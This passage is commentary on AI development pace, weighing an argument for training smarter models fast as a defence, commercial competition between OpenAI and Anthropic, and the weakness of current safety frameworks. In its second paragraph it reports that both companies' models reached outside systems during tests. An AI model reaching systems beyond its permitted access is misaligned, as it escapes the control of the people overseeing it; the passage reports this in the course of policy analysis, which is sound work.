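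Pachocki also thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI systems. Kahn calls this argument circular, since the proposed answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. A company could need strong defences against models that somebody else has built, so the argument isn't entirely circular. But the same reason would apply to every new generation of models, so a company can't use it to decide when to slow down.

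After their models reached outside systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that pacing development would make sense, Bloomberg reports. They were also competing hard for business customers. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's stock-market listing was days away. Each had a strong commercial reason not to be the only one to slow down, which is the main argument for common rules that an outside body enforces.

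Turning the present frameworks into law would not be enough to slow research at this stage, because OpenAI's policy already allowed the company to release a model rated High in self-improvement and to keep using it to develop the next one.
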